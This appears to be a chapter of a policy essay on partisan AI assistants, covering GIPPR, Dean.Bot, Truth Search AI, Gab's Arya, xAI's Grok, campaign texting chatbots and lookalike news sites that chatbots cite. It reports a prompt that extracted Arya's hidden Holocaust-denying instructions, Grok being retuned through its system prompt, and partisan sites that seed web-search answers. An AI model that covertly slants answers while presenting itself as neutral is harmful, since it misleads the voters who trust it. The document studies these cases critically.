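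Longoni and colleagues also compared algorithms with brands. People thought another algorithm was more likely to repeat an error (5.14) than another brand was (4.21), and they blamed the brand's error mostly on its staff. An AI assistant is both an algorithm and a brand, so the spread of a scandal may depend on whether people blame the algorithm or the brand. If the training data made ChatGPT partisan, people may reasonably suspect other models of the same fault, but Brockman's donation gives them no reason to suspect Gemini.

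### Scandals that spread across an industry

Well-known brands can still suffer badly from a competitor's scandal. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimated the effect on other German carmakers, such as BMW, by comparing changes in their sales with changes at carmakers from other countries. The scandal reduced the value buyers put on the other German companies' cars by an average of $2,057 and cut their annual sales by 34.6%.

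The loss fell on companies that buyers associated with Volkswagen because they were German. The comparison can't show whether the scandal also hurt the rest of the industry, since a loss of trust that affected all carmakers equally would leave no gap to measure. And if some buyers switched from BMW to Toyota, the gap would overstate BMW's loss. A scandal over one assistant might likewise spread mainly to other assistants that people group with it, perhaps because they run on the same model or because their owners support the same party.

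How far a loss of trust spreads also depends on which brand is at fault. Longoni and colleagues cite earlier research in which a scandal spread further when the company, or the feature at fault, was typical of its category. In Zou's survey, ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Grok for 2%. A political scandal over ChatGPT would therefore probably damage trust in other assistants more than one over Grok, which people can dismiss as peculiar to Musk.

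### How shared the reputation is and how to measure it

A loss of trust in one assistant probably spreads to others when that assistant is little known, but only weakly when it is famous. People already distinguish Grok from Perplexity and ChatGPT from Claude, and the one experiment that dealt with political bias found at most a small fall in general trust. A large company caught slanting its assistant would probably bear most of the damage itself. But an obscure app has little reputation to lose, so a scandal over it would mostly harm people's trust in other unfamiliar apps, including honest ones.

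An experiment could directly measure whether a loss of trust in one chatbot spreads to another. In one earlier experiment, people used a liberal and a conservative chatbot one after the other. But everyone started with a partisan chatbot, so there was no group to show how people would have reacted to the second one if they hadn't used the first.

A better design would begin by asking people how politically neutral they think three assistants are: ChatGPT, Gemini and a new one they have never heard of. Researchers would then randomly assign each person to read one of four texts:

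- An article that has nothing to do with AI or politics.
- A report that ChatGPT had secret instructions to favour one party.
- A report that ChatGPT's owners had donated to that party.
- A politician's claim that all assistants favour that party.

Neither report would mention Gemini or the new assistant. Each participant would then talk to one of these two assistants while it argued for a policy, and afterwards rate all three assistants again. The conversation is necessary because earlier warnings sometimes changed people's trust without changing how much they were persuaded, or the reverse. If the reports were fictional, the researchers would have to tell participants so at the end.

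The main result would be the fall in perceived neutrality for Gemini or the new assistant, divided by the fall for ChatGPT. In a market like the ten-deployer example, a figure well above 26% would support the commons argument, and a figure near zero would mean that the damage is limited to the offender. Responses to the politician's claim would show the effect of a direct accusation against every assistant, so that researchers could distinguish it from spillover. Researchers should report Democrats and Republicans separately, because a rise in one party could hide a fall in the other. They should also ask about a newspaper, to check whether the reports simply made people more cynical about every source.

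The experiment would need about 1,570 people in each group, or about 6,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as d = 0.10. Adjusting for the ratings people gave before the reading could roughly halve the number needed if those ratings predicted the later ones well. The researchers should also question everyone again a month later, since a loss of trust that fades within weeks would do much less harm to other assistants than one that lasts until the next election.

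## Partisan assistants built on general models

According to premise 4, a partisan deployer can gain from the public's trust in assistants while others bear part of the harm. Companies and political groups have been building partisan assistants on general models since 2023, so the premise can be checked against real products.

### Two bots that OpenAI cut off

In 2023 the company behind TUSK, a web browser marketed as free of censorship, released a conservative chatbot called GIPPR, after Ronald Reagan's nickname. It ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT technology. Fox Business' *New conservative AI chatbot drops, named after President Reagan* reports that TUSK founder Jeff Bermant's team spent a few months teaching it conservative principles. That could mean a system prompt, fine-tuning or both.

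GIPPR disclosed its political leaning to users. When Fox asked about the president, GIPPR replied, "As a right conservative AI, I don't view Joe Biden favorably." It also praised Donald Trump's dedication to putting America first.

About a month later, TUSK announced that OpenAI had forced it to take GIPPR down. Fox Business' *OpenAI forces shutdown of conservative ChatGPT-powered AI bot, creator claims* gives TUSK's account, and OpenAI did not immediately comment. According to TUSK, OpenAI cited its rules on "deceptive activity and coordinated inauthentic behavior", a phrase that usually refers to networks of fake accounts. If that was the reason, it was a weak one, because a bot that calls itself conservative isn't deceiving anyone about its politics. OpenAI might have allowed GIPPR under its 2025 *Model Spec*, which lets developers give a model a political stance.

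Bermant used the shutdown to argue that OpenAI wanted its technology to favour the left. A developer that removes a partisan product can easily look partisan itself, especially if it doesn't explain why.

In January 2024 a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited money on an election independently of the candidate, hired the start-up Delphi to build Dean.Bot, a voice bot that lasted only a few days. It imitated the voice and drew on the ideas of Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman who was challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic nomination. The bot ran on ChatGPT's platform (Moran, 2024, *AI has entered the race to primary Joe Biden*). Its website carried a disclaimer that it was an AI and might be wrong.

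OpenAI's rules at the time banned political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent. According to NY1's *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024), OpenAI suspended Delphi's account after The Washington Post pointed out the ban on campaigning. Delphi apologised and barred political customers from its platform.

Matt Krisiloff, who co-founded the super PAC and was once chief of staff to OpenAI's chief executive, told the Post that he had already asked Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source technology. The new version stayed online until Delphi disabled it in response to the suspension. Delphi did this even though the new version was no longer supposed to use OpenAI's model, perhaps because it needed OpenAI for its other products. A deployer with no other business to protect could have kept the new version online.

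### Changing the sources and changing the answers

Truth Search AI is a search tool on Truth Social, a social network owned by Trump Media, whose largest shareholder is Donald Trump. The tool launched in August 2025 and runs on a service Perplexity sells to developers, which lets them choose the websites an answer may draw on.

Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* describes a test that put seven questions, such as whether Trump lost the 2020 election, to both Truth Social's search tool and Perplexity's public site. The answers were mostly similar, but the two tools shared no sources. Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, for all seven answers on Truth Social. Perplexity's public site cited a wider range, including Wikipedia, NPR and Politico.

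Truth Social's announcement didn't mention any limits on sources, and Perplexity knew little more than the users did. *New chatbot on Trump's Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him* (Harwell, 2025) reports that a Perplexity spokesman first said Truth Social had restricted the sources. He then qualified this, saying it probably had, because Perplexity doesn't see what developers do with its service. He called the selection "their choice for their audience".

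The tool gave Harwell answers that disagreed with Trump. It told him that tariffs are a tax on Americans, that nobody stole the 2020 election and that the Trump family's cryptocurrency investments could be a conflict of interest. The Independent's *Trump's own Truth Social AI tool is calling BS on his claims* describes a test that the news site The Bulwark ran a few months later, in which the tool again disputed Trump's claims about tariffs and the election.

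In *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, tested the tool more systematically. It gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta's Llama, Truth Search AI and Arya, from the far-right social network Gab. The Political Compass Test asks how strongly people agree with 62 statements and scores their economic and social views separately. A 16-question quiz from Pew sorts people into groups ranging from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

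The researchers put each question in a new chat, had the chatbot generate three answers and used the most frequent one. If a chatbot refused, they told it up to five times to pick one of the options. Most chose one after one or two reminders, but Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused.

Truth Search AI cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, yet it scored left of centre on both parts of the Political Compass, and Pew's quiz classified it as "outsider left". Many of the sources were barely relevant to the question. When the researchers asked whether public money should support independent broadcasters, the tool cited one article about public broadcasting and others on subjects such as the Chinese Communist Party.

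Changing an assistant's sources does not necessarily change its answers. The model also uses what it learned in training, and can answer a quiz question about abortion or globalisation with little help from an article. Conservative outlets also report many facts that conservatives may not like. When Harwell asked Truth Search AI to name the best president, it said that polls showed Barack Obama was the most popular living one, and cited Fox News.

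These tests probably understate how much the choice of sources can matter. The quizzes were mostly about values, and Axios asked mostly about well-documented events that the model would have known about anyway. For news that breaks after its training ends, a model depends almost entirely on its sources. *Going Nuclear* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article, describes asking the tool for the latest news on the Iran war. All ten sources the tool cited were from Fox News. An answer like that could leave out whatever Fox didn't cover, and a reader couldn't tell.

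The restricted sources might even make unwelcome answers more convincing. A Trump supporter may be more willing to accept that Trump lost in 2020 if the answer links to Fox News, which has no obvious interest in saying so.

Gab changed the answers its chatbot, Arya, gives. Gilbert, in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*, reports that Arya, when prompted to reveal its instructions, produced a list that included "You believe the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" and "You are against vaccines". A chatbot can misreport its instructions, but this list is consistent with Arya's later posts on X. *Gab AI* (2025), a report by FCAS, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, found that some of those posts questioned the Holocaust's death toll.

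FCAS says that Gab trained the underlying model on posts from its own network, but also that no information about the training is public. So it is unclear whether Gab started from another company's model, or whether any supplier could have cut off Gab's access.

In the Brookings test, Arya was the most conservative of the seven chatbots on both parts of the Political Compass, and its answers to Pew's quiz placed it in the "faith and flag conservative" group. Asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. Nearly all the other chatbots gave both parties 50 or declined to answer.

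But Arya was also erratic. When asked each of the 80 questions three times, it gave inconsistent answers to 34 of them (42.5%), and it sometimes garbled the options, turning "Strongly agree" into "ly agreeStrong". Brookings attributes the conservative answers to fine-tuning, and clumsy fine-tuning might explain the garbling too. Someone who asked each question only once would miss most of the inconsistency. Anyone who noticed it would have reason to doubt Arya's competence, whatever they thought of its politics.

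Political quizzes are a crude measure, as Brookings acknowledges. They force a chatbot to choose between fixed options, which people rarely ask it to do, and they can't show how it behaves in a long conversation. They are better at detecting a large difference, such as the one between Arya and Truth Search AI, than at measuring the exact political position of either.

### How xAI retuned Grok

xAI changed the answers of its own model, Grok. The company says that Grok is committed to "political neutrality", but in 2025 it repeatedly rewrote the system prompt of the version on X, sometimes after complaints from Elon Musk.

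In June of that year, Grok told an X user that violence by right-wing Americans tends to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. In early July, xAI added an instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI also told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect views if it could substantiate them. Soon after, a user reported that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and had cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

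According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the Times measured the effect of such changes by asking Grok 41 political questions through xAI's developer interface, using xAI's system prompts from different dates. With the May prompt, Grok wouldn't say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July 6 prompt, it said that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

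By July 11, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, particularly on the government and the economy. But FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as also finding that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. A new instruction can change an assistant's answers overnight, but the company that writes it can't easily control which answers change or how far. After xAI told Grok to be politically incorrect, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction.

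Brookings also found that Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier researcher's test, though Pew's quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". Brookings considers fine-tuning the most likely cause. The Times produced much of the same shift by changing only the system prompt, so fine-tuning may not have been necessary.

The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't have these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. A company that builds an honest product on that version could still get a bad reputation from the slant of the Grok on X, even though its own product wouldn't have that slant. Premise 4 describes this kind of harm to others, although the Times did not look for evidence that any business had suffered it.

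xAI said that it hadn't approved every change. In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that the company's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. In May, a staff member added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, which Grok repeated in public until xAI disabled it.

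One slant may have appeared without anyone asking for it. When Grok 4 came out in July, users noticed that it searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about topics such as immigration and the war in Gaza. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that the system prompt contained no instruction to do this, but did contain one to look for sources representing all sides. The programmer Simon Willison suggested that Grok was using Musk's opinions as a guide to its own because he owned xAI. xAI said this was wrong for a truth-seeking AI and instructed Grok to rely on its "independent analysis". Users who had asked about immigration before then might have received Musk's view as the opinion of a neutral assistant.

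### Chatbots that text voters

In 2026, campaigns began using chatbots on a larger scale, mostly by text message. Convos, a start-up founded in 2025, builds them for campaigns and political groups. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* explains that a client supplies material such as the candidate's biography and policies, which Convos uses to set up an AI agent. The voter receives a short opening text, and the agent answers any reply.

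Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election that April, a group called Defend Our Courts used Convos to support the liberal judge Chris Taylor. It texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided, and just over 10,000 replied, slightly less than 1%. One message, quoted in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), asked whether the voter had any questions about the judge's record "and why it matters", and continued, "I'm a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions any time". Taylor won easily, but the chatbot is unlikely to have been the reason, since it had so few conversations.

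Tom Carroll, a founder of Convos, told the station that his product differs from ChatGPT because it relies only on data from Defend Our Courts. He is probably describing its sources, not the model that writes its replies. Carroll also says it can respond within 30 seconds in any language, and no model could learn every language from one group's campaign material. Convos almost certainly runs on someone's general language model, but the company hasn't said whose in its interviews about the product, so voters can't tell which supplier to complain to.

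As with Truth Search AI, the client chooses the sources for Convos, but the choice should affect Convos's answers much more. General models are trained on a great deal of text about Donald Trump and very little about a state judge. If Defend Our Courts leaves a controversial ruling out of its material, the agent may have no other source of information about it.

This business is growing quickly. According to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Convos worked with 10 campaigns in its first year and had about 50 by July 2026. A competitor, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, some lasting hours. Sellers told NPR that campaigns prefer not to discuss their use of such tools publicly, partly because they don't know how voters would react. A Republican operative quoted in Axios' *GOP campaigns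 go all-in on AI* (2026) expects AI agents to phone voters and try to persuade them.

Campaigns in California and North Dakota that use a virtual assistant to talk to voters must say so in the first message. Elsewhere, Convos encourages its clients to disclose this but doesn't require it. Its co-founder Andrew Missey says that some people are more willing to reply, and have longer conversations, when they know they are talking to an AI. That is only his impression, but if he is right, disclosure can help campaigns as well as voters. Voters still can't learn from the disclosure whether the AI is neutral, and some may assume that it is.

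### Open and disguised partisanship

An assistant can openly take a side and still benefit from the belief that assistants are neutral. One can test whether it does by imagining that everyone stopped believing this. Dean.Bot would have lost almost nothing, because nobody expects a chatbot imitating a candidate to be impartial, but Grok would have lost a good deal of its influence over people who use it to settle arguments.

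| Product | Does it announce a side? | Does it benefit from a reputation for neutrality? |
|---|---|---|
| GIPPR | Yes, in its name and many answers | A little, through its maker's advertising |
| Dean.Bot | Yes, it speaks as the candidate | Hardly at all |
| Arya | Yes, in Gab's promotion | Hardly on Gab, perhaps more on X |
| Truth Search AI | No, but it is on Trump's network | Yes, through Perplexity's name |
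| Convos | Partly, by naming the candidate it supports | Yes, by speaking as a helpful assistant |
| Grok | No, xAI advertises it as neutral | Yes, more than any of the others |

The same product can fall into different categories depending on where people find it. Gab's founder, Andrew Torba, boasts that Arya tests in the "right-wing quadrant" of the Political Compass, so its users on Gab know what they are getting. But since July 2025, people on X have also been able to tag Arya in public threads, as they do with Grok. FCAS counted more than 56,000 replies in the first few weeks. Many people who saw them may never have heard of Gab, and would have seen only an AI answering a question.

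Truth Search AI is harder to classify. It conceals its choice of sources and could use Perplexity's good reputation to mislead people, but its answers have so far shown little sign of a conservative slant. On the questions reporters tried, its answers were mostly the same as Perplexity's would have been.

These products support only part of premise 4. The openly partisan ones gained little from the belief that AI assistants are neutral. Grok gained more, but much of the blame also fell on xAI's own brand. A campaign chatbot fits the premise best, because the campaign ends on election day and voters don't know whose model it uses. Nobody has measured whether any of these products reduced trust in other assistants. The evidence is also skewed towards the products that were easiest to notice, since the table wouldn't include a campaign assistant that had successfully passed as a neutral voting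 guide.

### A conservative assistant that promises fairness

Bermant called GIPPR the only AI bot that was "fair and balanced", the slogan of Fox News for many years. GIPPR described itself as conservative in its answers but was advertised as fair, so it seems to belong in two categories at once.

Bermant may have meant only that conservatives are right. Most people with strong political views think their own side sees things as they are, and readers know to discount such claims. Someone who has just read "As a right conservative AI" is unlikely to mistake what follows for a neutral view. By this reasoning, GIPPR is openly partisan and its advertising is ordinary boasting.

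But this only works if the label is in the answers. When Fox asked GIPPR about teaching young children about gender identity, it first said that "as an AI it isn't my place to comment", which is how a neutral assistant might decline. It then said that, as a conservative AI, it believed such discussions should be left to parents. If someone had shared the answer without the words "as a conservative AI", it would have looked like the opinion of a machine with no stake in the matter.

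The promise of fairness is also easy to test, because anyone could have asked GIPPR the same questions about Biden and Trump and compared the answers. When Fox did this, GIPPR condemned one and praised the other. Such an assistant should count as openly partisan if its answers are labelled as such, but its maker has still made a false claim about it. People who believe the claim and then see the answers may become more sceptical when an honest company says its assistant is fair. At GIPPR's launch, Bermant said his team was open to developing an unbiased chatbot, so he evidently knew that GIPPR was not one.

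### A campaign chatbot that sounds neutral

A campaign chatbot can name its sponsor and still sound like a neutral helper. Defend Our Courts said its chatbot would help voters "make an informed decision", and Carroll told Deseret News (2026) that Convos is "just as much a tool for the voter". According to the same article, campaigns receive detailed information on the questions and concerns that come up most often in the conversations.

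Carroll also compares the chatbot to a campaign volunteer, which is the best argument that it deceives nobody. A volunteer can be friendly and useful, and nobody expects her to list the other candidate's strengths. A voter who knows that a text comes from a candidate's supporters can allow for its bias in the same way.

People expect different things from an assistant than from a campaign volunteer. Suppose a voter asks the campaign's chatbot which of the two judges has more experience, and the opponent does. He might expect a "virtual assistant" to tell him, as ChatGPT would, though he would expect a volunteer to change the subject. If the chatbot's material covers only one judge, it can't compare the two fairly, even if nobody has told it to mislead him.

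Naming the sponsor probably doesn't correct this expectation. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the chatbot persuaded people who knew that a campaign was behind the conversation, and its effect halved only when they also saw the chatbot's instructions. So a campaign chatbot that names its sponsor but otherwise behaves like a neutral helper is better described as partly disguised. It would be open if it said at the start that it works for one candidate and that its information comes only from her supporters.

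A chatbot can also make its side obvious by speaking as the candidate. *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that IONCandidate, a texting tool launched in June 2026, does this and passes sensitive or complex exchanges to human staff. This approach does not rely on assistants' reputation for neutrality, but voters may wrongly think the candidate is writing to them personally.

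### The claim to be correcting a bias

The people who build conservative assistants say they are correcting an existing bias. Bermant started GIPPR because he found ChatGPT's answers "very progressive", and Musk has made similar complaints about Grok. They have a point, since mainstream assistants do lean left on the quizzes Brookings used. If the underlying model leans left, an assistant pushed to the right could end up closer to the centre than an unmodified one.

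This argument justifies only enough change to correct the original bias. Someone correcting a bias would measure it, adjust the assistant and stop when it treated both sides alike. Arya's ratings of 20 for Democrats and 70 for Republicans go far beyond that, as do GIPPR's answers on Biden and Trump. Grok's case is less clear, because its answers moved in both directions and it still scored as liberal on one quiz.

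The argument is also much weaker for questions of fact. Musk objected to Grok's answer on political violence, which several studies supported, and after the fix Grok gave one he was more likely to agree with. If the first answer was wrong, the way to correct it was with better studies, because an instruction to distrust the media changes the conclusion without adding evidence.

Brookings opposes building conservative alternatives because it expects them to divide the public further. But a range of openly partisan assistants could also give a fair view of a dispute to people who consulted more than one. However, most participants in He and colleagues' study chose the fact-checker that shared their politics. The makers would also have to say which side they are on, though a company that sincerely believes it is correcting a bias has no obvious reason to hide the correction.

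## Partisan material repeated by general assistants

A political group can exploit assistants' reputation for neutrality without building its own assistant. It can publish partisan material that ChatGPT or Gemini will find in a web search, summarise and repeat in the same even tone as everything else. Truth Social chose the conservative sources for its own search tool, but here an outsider gets material into an assistant whose developer never agreed to carry it.

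Many of the known cases involve websites made to look like local newspapers, a tactic older than chatbots. Axios' *National Democrats mimic news sites to influence voters in Colorado* (2022) counted at least 51 such sites set up by Democratic operatives, with names like the Mile High Sentinel. Candidates cited the sites in their advertising, so an attack written by their own side seemed to come from a newspaper. Columbia Journalism Review examined 92 mailers from a group that works to elect Democrats to state legislatures and found 69 citations of one short-lived site, the Main Street Sentinel. Conservatives have a similar network, Metric Media, which also offers campaigns robocalls, text messages and printed newspapers, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

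Readers can usually tell that a campaign mailer favours one side, whatever websites it cites. When ChatGPT cites the same websites, the citation comes from a source with no obvious stake in the race.

### From web page to answer

In June 2026 the Alaska Navigator, which bills itself as "independent news covering the Last Frontier", published an article saying that Dan Sullivan, a Republican senator running for re-election, was "leading efforts" against fentanyl. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* reports that the Navigator belongs to One Nation, a group that works with the Senate Republicans' super PAC. The Navigator's main evidence was that Sullivan had voted for a bill, as had 83 other senators. He wasn't its sponsor, and he became a co-sponsor only about a week before the Senate passed it.

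Suppose a voter asks an assistant what Sullivan has done about fentanyl. The article could reach her in four steps:

1. The assistant turns her question into a web search. Few outlets have written about one senator's record on one drug, so an article with both names in its headline is a good match.
2. The assistant takes the passages that bear on the question. One Nation's name appears only in small, faint type at the bottom of the website and has nothing to do with fentanyl, so the assistant will probably leave it out.
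3. The assistant combines the passages with other material and writes an answer in its own words. A sentence about Sullivan leading the fight against fentanyl might follow a fact from a government website.
4. The assistant adds links to its sources. The voter sees the name Alaska Navigator, which sounds like a newspaper.

To find the sponsor, she would have to open the link, scroll to the bottom and notice the faint type. If she had gone to the website herself, she might at least have seen the other headlines, including "Opinion: Dan Sullivan has earned another term by delivering for Alaska".

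The operators also make such sites look established. One Nation registered the Navigator's web address in March 2026, but the site includes an article dated January, which someone added with a tool called FakerPress. Another of its sites, the Peach State Post, copied an entire story from an Atlanta news website. Creating a site takes little time or money. Futurism's *Sloperation Down* describes a man who owned several AI-written local news sites, apparently for commercial reasons, and said he could make one in under 20 minutes with a $10 domain name.

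Similar names add to the confusion. The Juneau Independent, which reported on these sites, had to explain that it had no connection with the Alaska Independent, a partisan site covering the same Senate race. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots also sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian imitations.

### Sixteen articles about one candidate

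On October 30, 2026, four days before the midterms, NPR reported that ChatGPT had cited a network of lookalike sites in 19 responses about competitive House races, about half of those NPR tested. Ten of the sites each promoted one Democratic candidate. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) summarises the investigation.

When NPR asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first. It said he had the "Most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann. Its source code labels them as news articles, and search software can read that label, though most readers would never see it.

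The security firm VisionHeight found that the ten sites belong to a network of 37 that promotes candidates for federal, state and local office, most of them Democrats. Each of the ten House candidates also has a second site, which publishes opinion articles urging people to vote for that candidate. NPR couldn't find out who runs the network, and the groups it asked either denied involvement or didn't reply.

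ChatGPT may have been right that McCann had the most detailed plan online. But it could compare only what it found, and someone had published 16 articles about one candidate. That publisher could influence the comparison without saying anything false or even mentioning an opponent, so a fact-checker might find nothing to correct.

ChatGPT could hardly have named a sponsor that NPR's reporters couldn't identify, but it could have told the user that the Beacon wrote about only one candidate. Google's products didn't promote the sites in NPR's test, so assistants can avoid this problem even when they search the web.

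### NewsGuard's audit of seven chatbots

A month earlier, on September 25, analysts from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had published a wider audit in Politico. The analysts picked a dozen lookalike sites, half of them on the left and half on the right, and asked seven chatbots election questions related to those sites. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, the only source mentioned in the text was a partisan site, though other links sometimes followed.

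The percentages fit 24 answers per chatbot, which gives the counts below.

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site, out of 24 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 | 29.2% |

With so few answers, the gap between ChatGPT and Copilot could easily be chance. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok probably isn't.

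Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. An assistant with no political preference could therefore favour whichever side publishes more.

Neither investigation shows how often assistants cite such sites when answering ordinary political questions. NPR asked about competitive House races, and NewsGuard built its prompts around sites it already knew about. Someone asking about a safe seat, or about how to register to vote, would probably see these sites cited much less often.

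NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Pew Research Center notes that NewsGuard is also launching a news chatbot that uses only sources it has rated as reliable. The more often ordinary chatbots cite bad sources, the more useful both products look. NPR's results support the audit's finding about ChatGPT, but not its figures for the other six chatbots.

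NewsGuard also helped NPR collect sources for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), in which chatbots failed less often than search engines despite being held to a stricter standard. A chatbot failed if it repeated a false story as true or did not challenge a false premise, while a search engine failed only if the relevant links on its first page offered nothing but false information. The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines did, so their advantage probably came from how they used their sources.

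Chatbots may therefore be better at rejecting false claims than at noticing one-sided sources. Other websites may have debunked a false claim, but they have little reason to rebut an accurate article about McCann's plans.

### Claims too new to check

Chatbots are worse at rejecting false claims that are too new to have been debunked. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, someone posted a video, probably made with AI, that falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it on its first day. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos. NewsGuard reported that Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the accusation on the morning of October 21. The AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the accusation.

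The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, which describes the case, argues that the chatbots gave the claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post". It attributes the failure to a data void, a topic with so little reliable information that anyone can fill the gap with their own material. The void around Talarico could close once reporters had looked into the video, but a House race that few journalists cover may have little independent reporting on a candidate's policies for the whole campaign.

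The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots and thinks it may only have benefited from them. But Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that foreign propaganda outlets often imitate real media mainly to get false claims into AI models. The aims of the American sites are also unclear. One Nation spent between $198,900 and $274,640 promoting its six sites on Meta's platforms, so it evidently wanted people to read them directly. The labels in the Beacon's source code could have been meant for ordinary search engines. A slanted answer misleads a voter just as much whether or not the publisher had chatbots in mind.

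### Campaigns that want chatbots to quote them

Campaigns also try to influence chatbots openly. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that Orchestra, a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, commissioned from Evertune, an AI marketing platform. Evertune compared chatbots' answers about the two candidates for Senate in Georgia, Democrat Jon Ossoff and Republican Mike Collins. The chatbots cited Ossoff's website more readily because its issue pages were detailed and clearly labelled.

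Evertune found that chatbots mostly cited news coverage, but that the most influential individual pages were explainers, from both news outlets and partisan sources. Chatbots also often cited YouTube clips of old interviews. Evertune advised campaigns to treat their websites as both reference works and fundraising tools, and to write pages that start with a problem, as voters' questions do.

Orchestra and Evertune both work in fields that benefit if campaigns worry about chatbots, but their estimate of 650,000 political prompts a week is surprisingly low. If 8% of American adults use chatbots for election information, as Pew found in October, that is more than 20 million people. At that rate, they would need over 30 weeks to ask one question each. Evertune probably counted a narrower set of questions.

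Nobody should object to Ossoff explaining his policies clearly. If an assistant then tells a voter how Ossoff's campaign website describes his housing plan, she can weigh the description knowing that it comes from his campaign. Publicity stops being legitimate when the publisher hides something that would change how much a reasonable reader trusted it. The Alaska Navigator fails this test because One Nation calls it independent and puts its own name where few people will look.

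Readers can allow for a newspaper's politics only if they know them, and calling a site "independent" encourages them to make no allowance. One Nation could reply that it does print its name and that newspapers have often taken sides. But in its ads on Meta's platforms, it disclosed that it had paid for the ads, not that it owned the site they advertised.

A message can also lose its attribution when its publisher has hidden nothing. Evertune found that chatbots described the Republican case on the economy more coherently than the Democratic one, and attributed this to Republicans presenting their case more consistently. If an assistant repeats that case as its own description of the economy, voters aren't told whose argument it is, just as they aren't on a lookalike site. The fault is then in the assistant's design, and the campaign has done nothing wrong.

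Once a chatbot has given a favourable answer, a campaign could quote it as a neutral verdict. Some X users already use Grok's replies this way in arguments, but there seems to be no well-documented case of a campaign doing it. A candidate could easily print a line like the one about the most detailed affordability plan in an advertisement, with ChatGPT's name underneath. Voters would have no way to know that the verdict rested on an anonymous site devoted to that candidate, or what question ChatGPT had been asked.

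### Who bears the cost

The publisher of a lookalike site has even less reason to hold back than a partisan deployer. In the example of ten deployers, the one that turned partisan bore part of the loss when trust in assistants fell, because it ran an assistant itself. A publisher that runs no assistant keeps the whole gain of 30, while the deployers bear the whole loss of 100. If someone exposes the site, the publisher can start another for a few dollars.

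Most of the blame is likely to fall on the assistant. After NPR's investigation, the public knew that ChatGPT had cited the sites but did not know who ran them. The three-to-one ratio in NewsGuard's audit could also seem to confirm complaints that assistants favour Democrats. The complaint would accurately describe what the chatbots cited in that test, even if no developer had intended the imbalance.

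A mainstream assistant also gives partisan material a better audience than a campaign chatbot could. Fewer than 1% of the voters Defend Our Courts texted replied to its chatbot. Material that ChatGPT repeats reaches people who asked it about the race, including some who would ignore a campaign text. When an assistant repeats material from a lookalike site, it pushes everyone who asks about the race towards the same candidate, whereas an assistant that remembers a user's politics may slant its answers towards that user's views.

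The publisher has much less control than a deployer. It can't write the assistant's instructions or decide how the assistant answers the voter's follow-up questions, and its material usually appears alongside other sources. A single answer from ChatGPT is therefore likely to be less slanted than one from a chatbot built to support a candidate. The harm to the public could still be greater, because far more people use ChatGPT and they have less reason to be wary.

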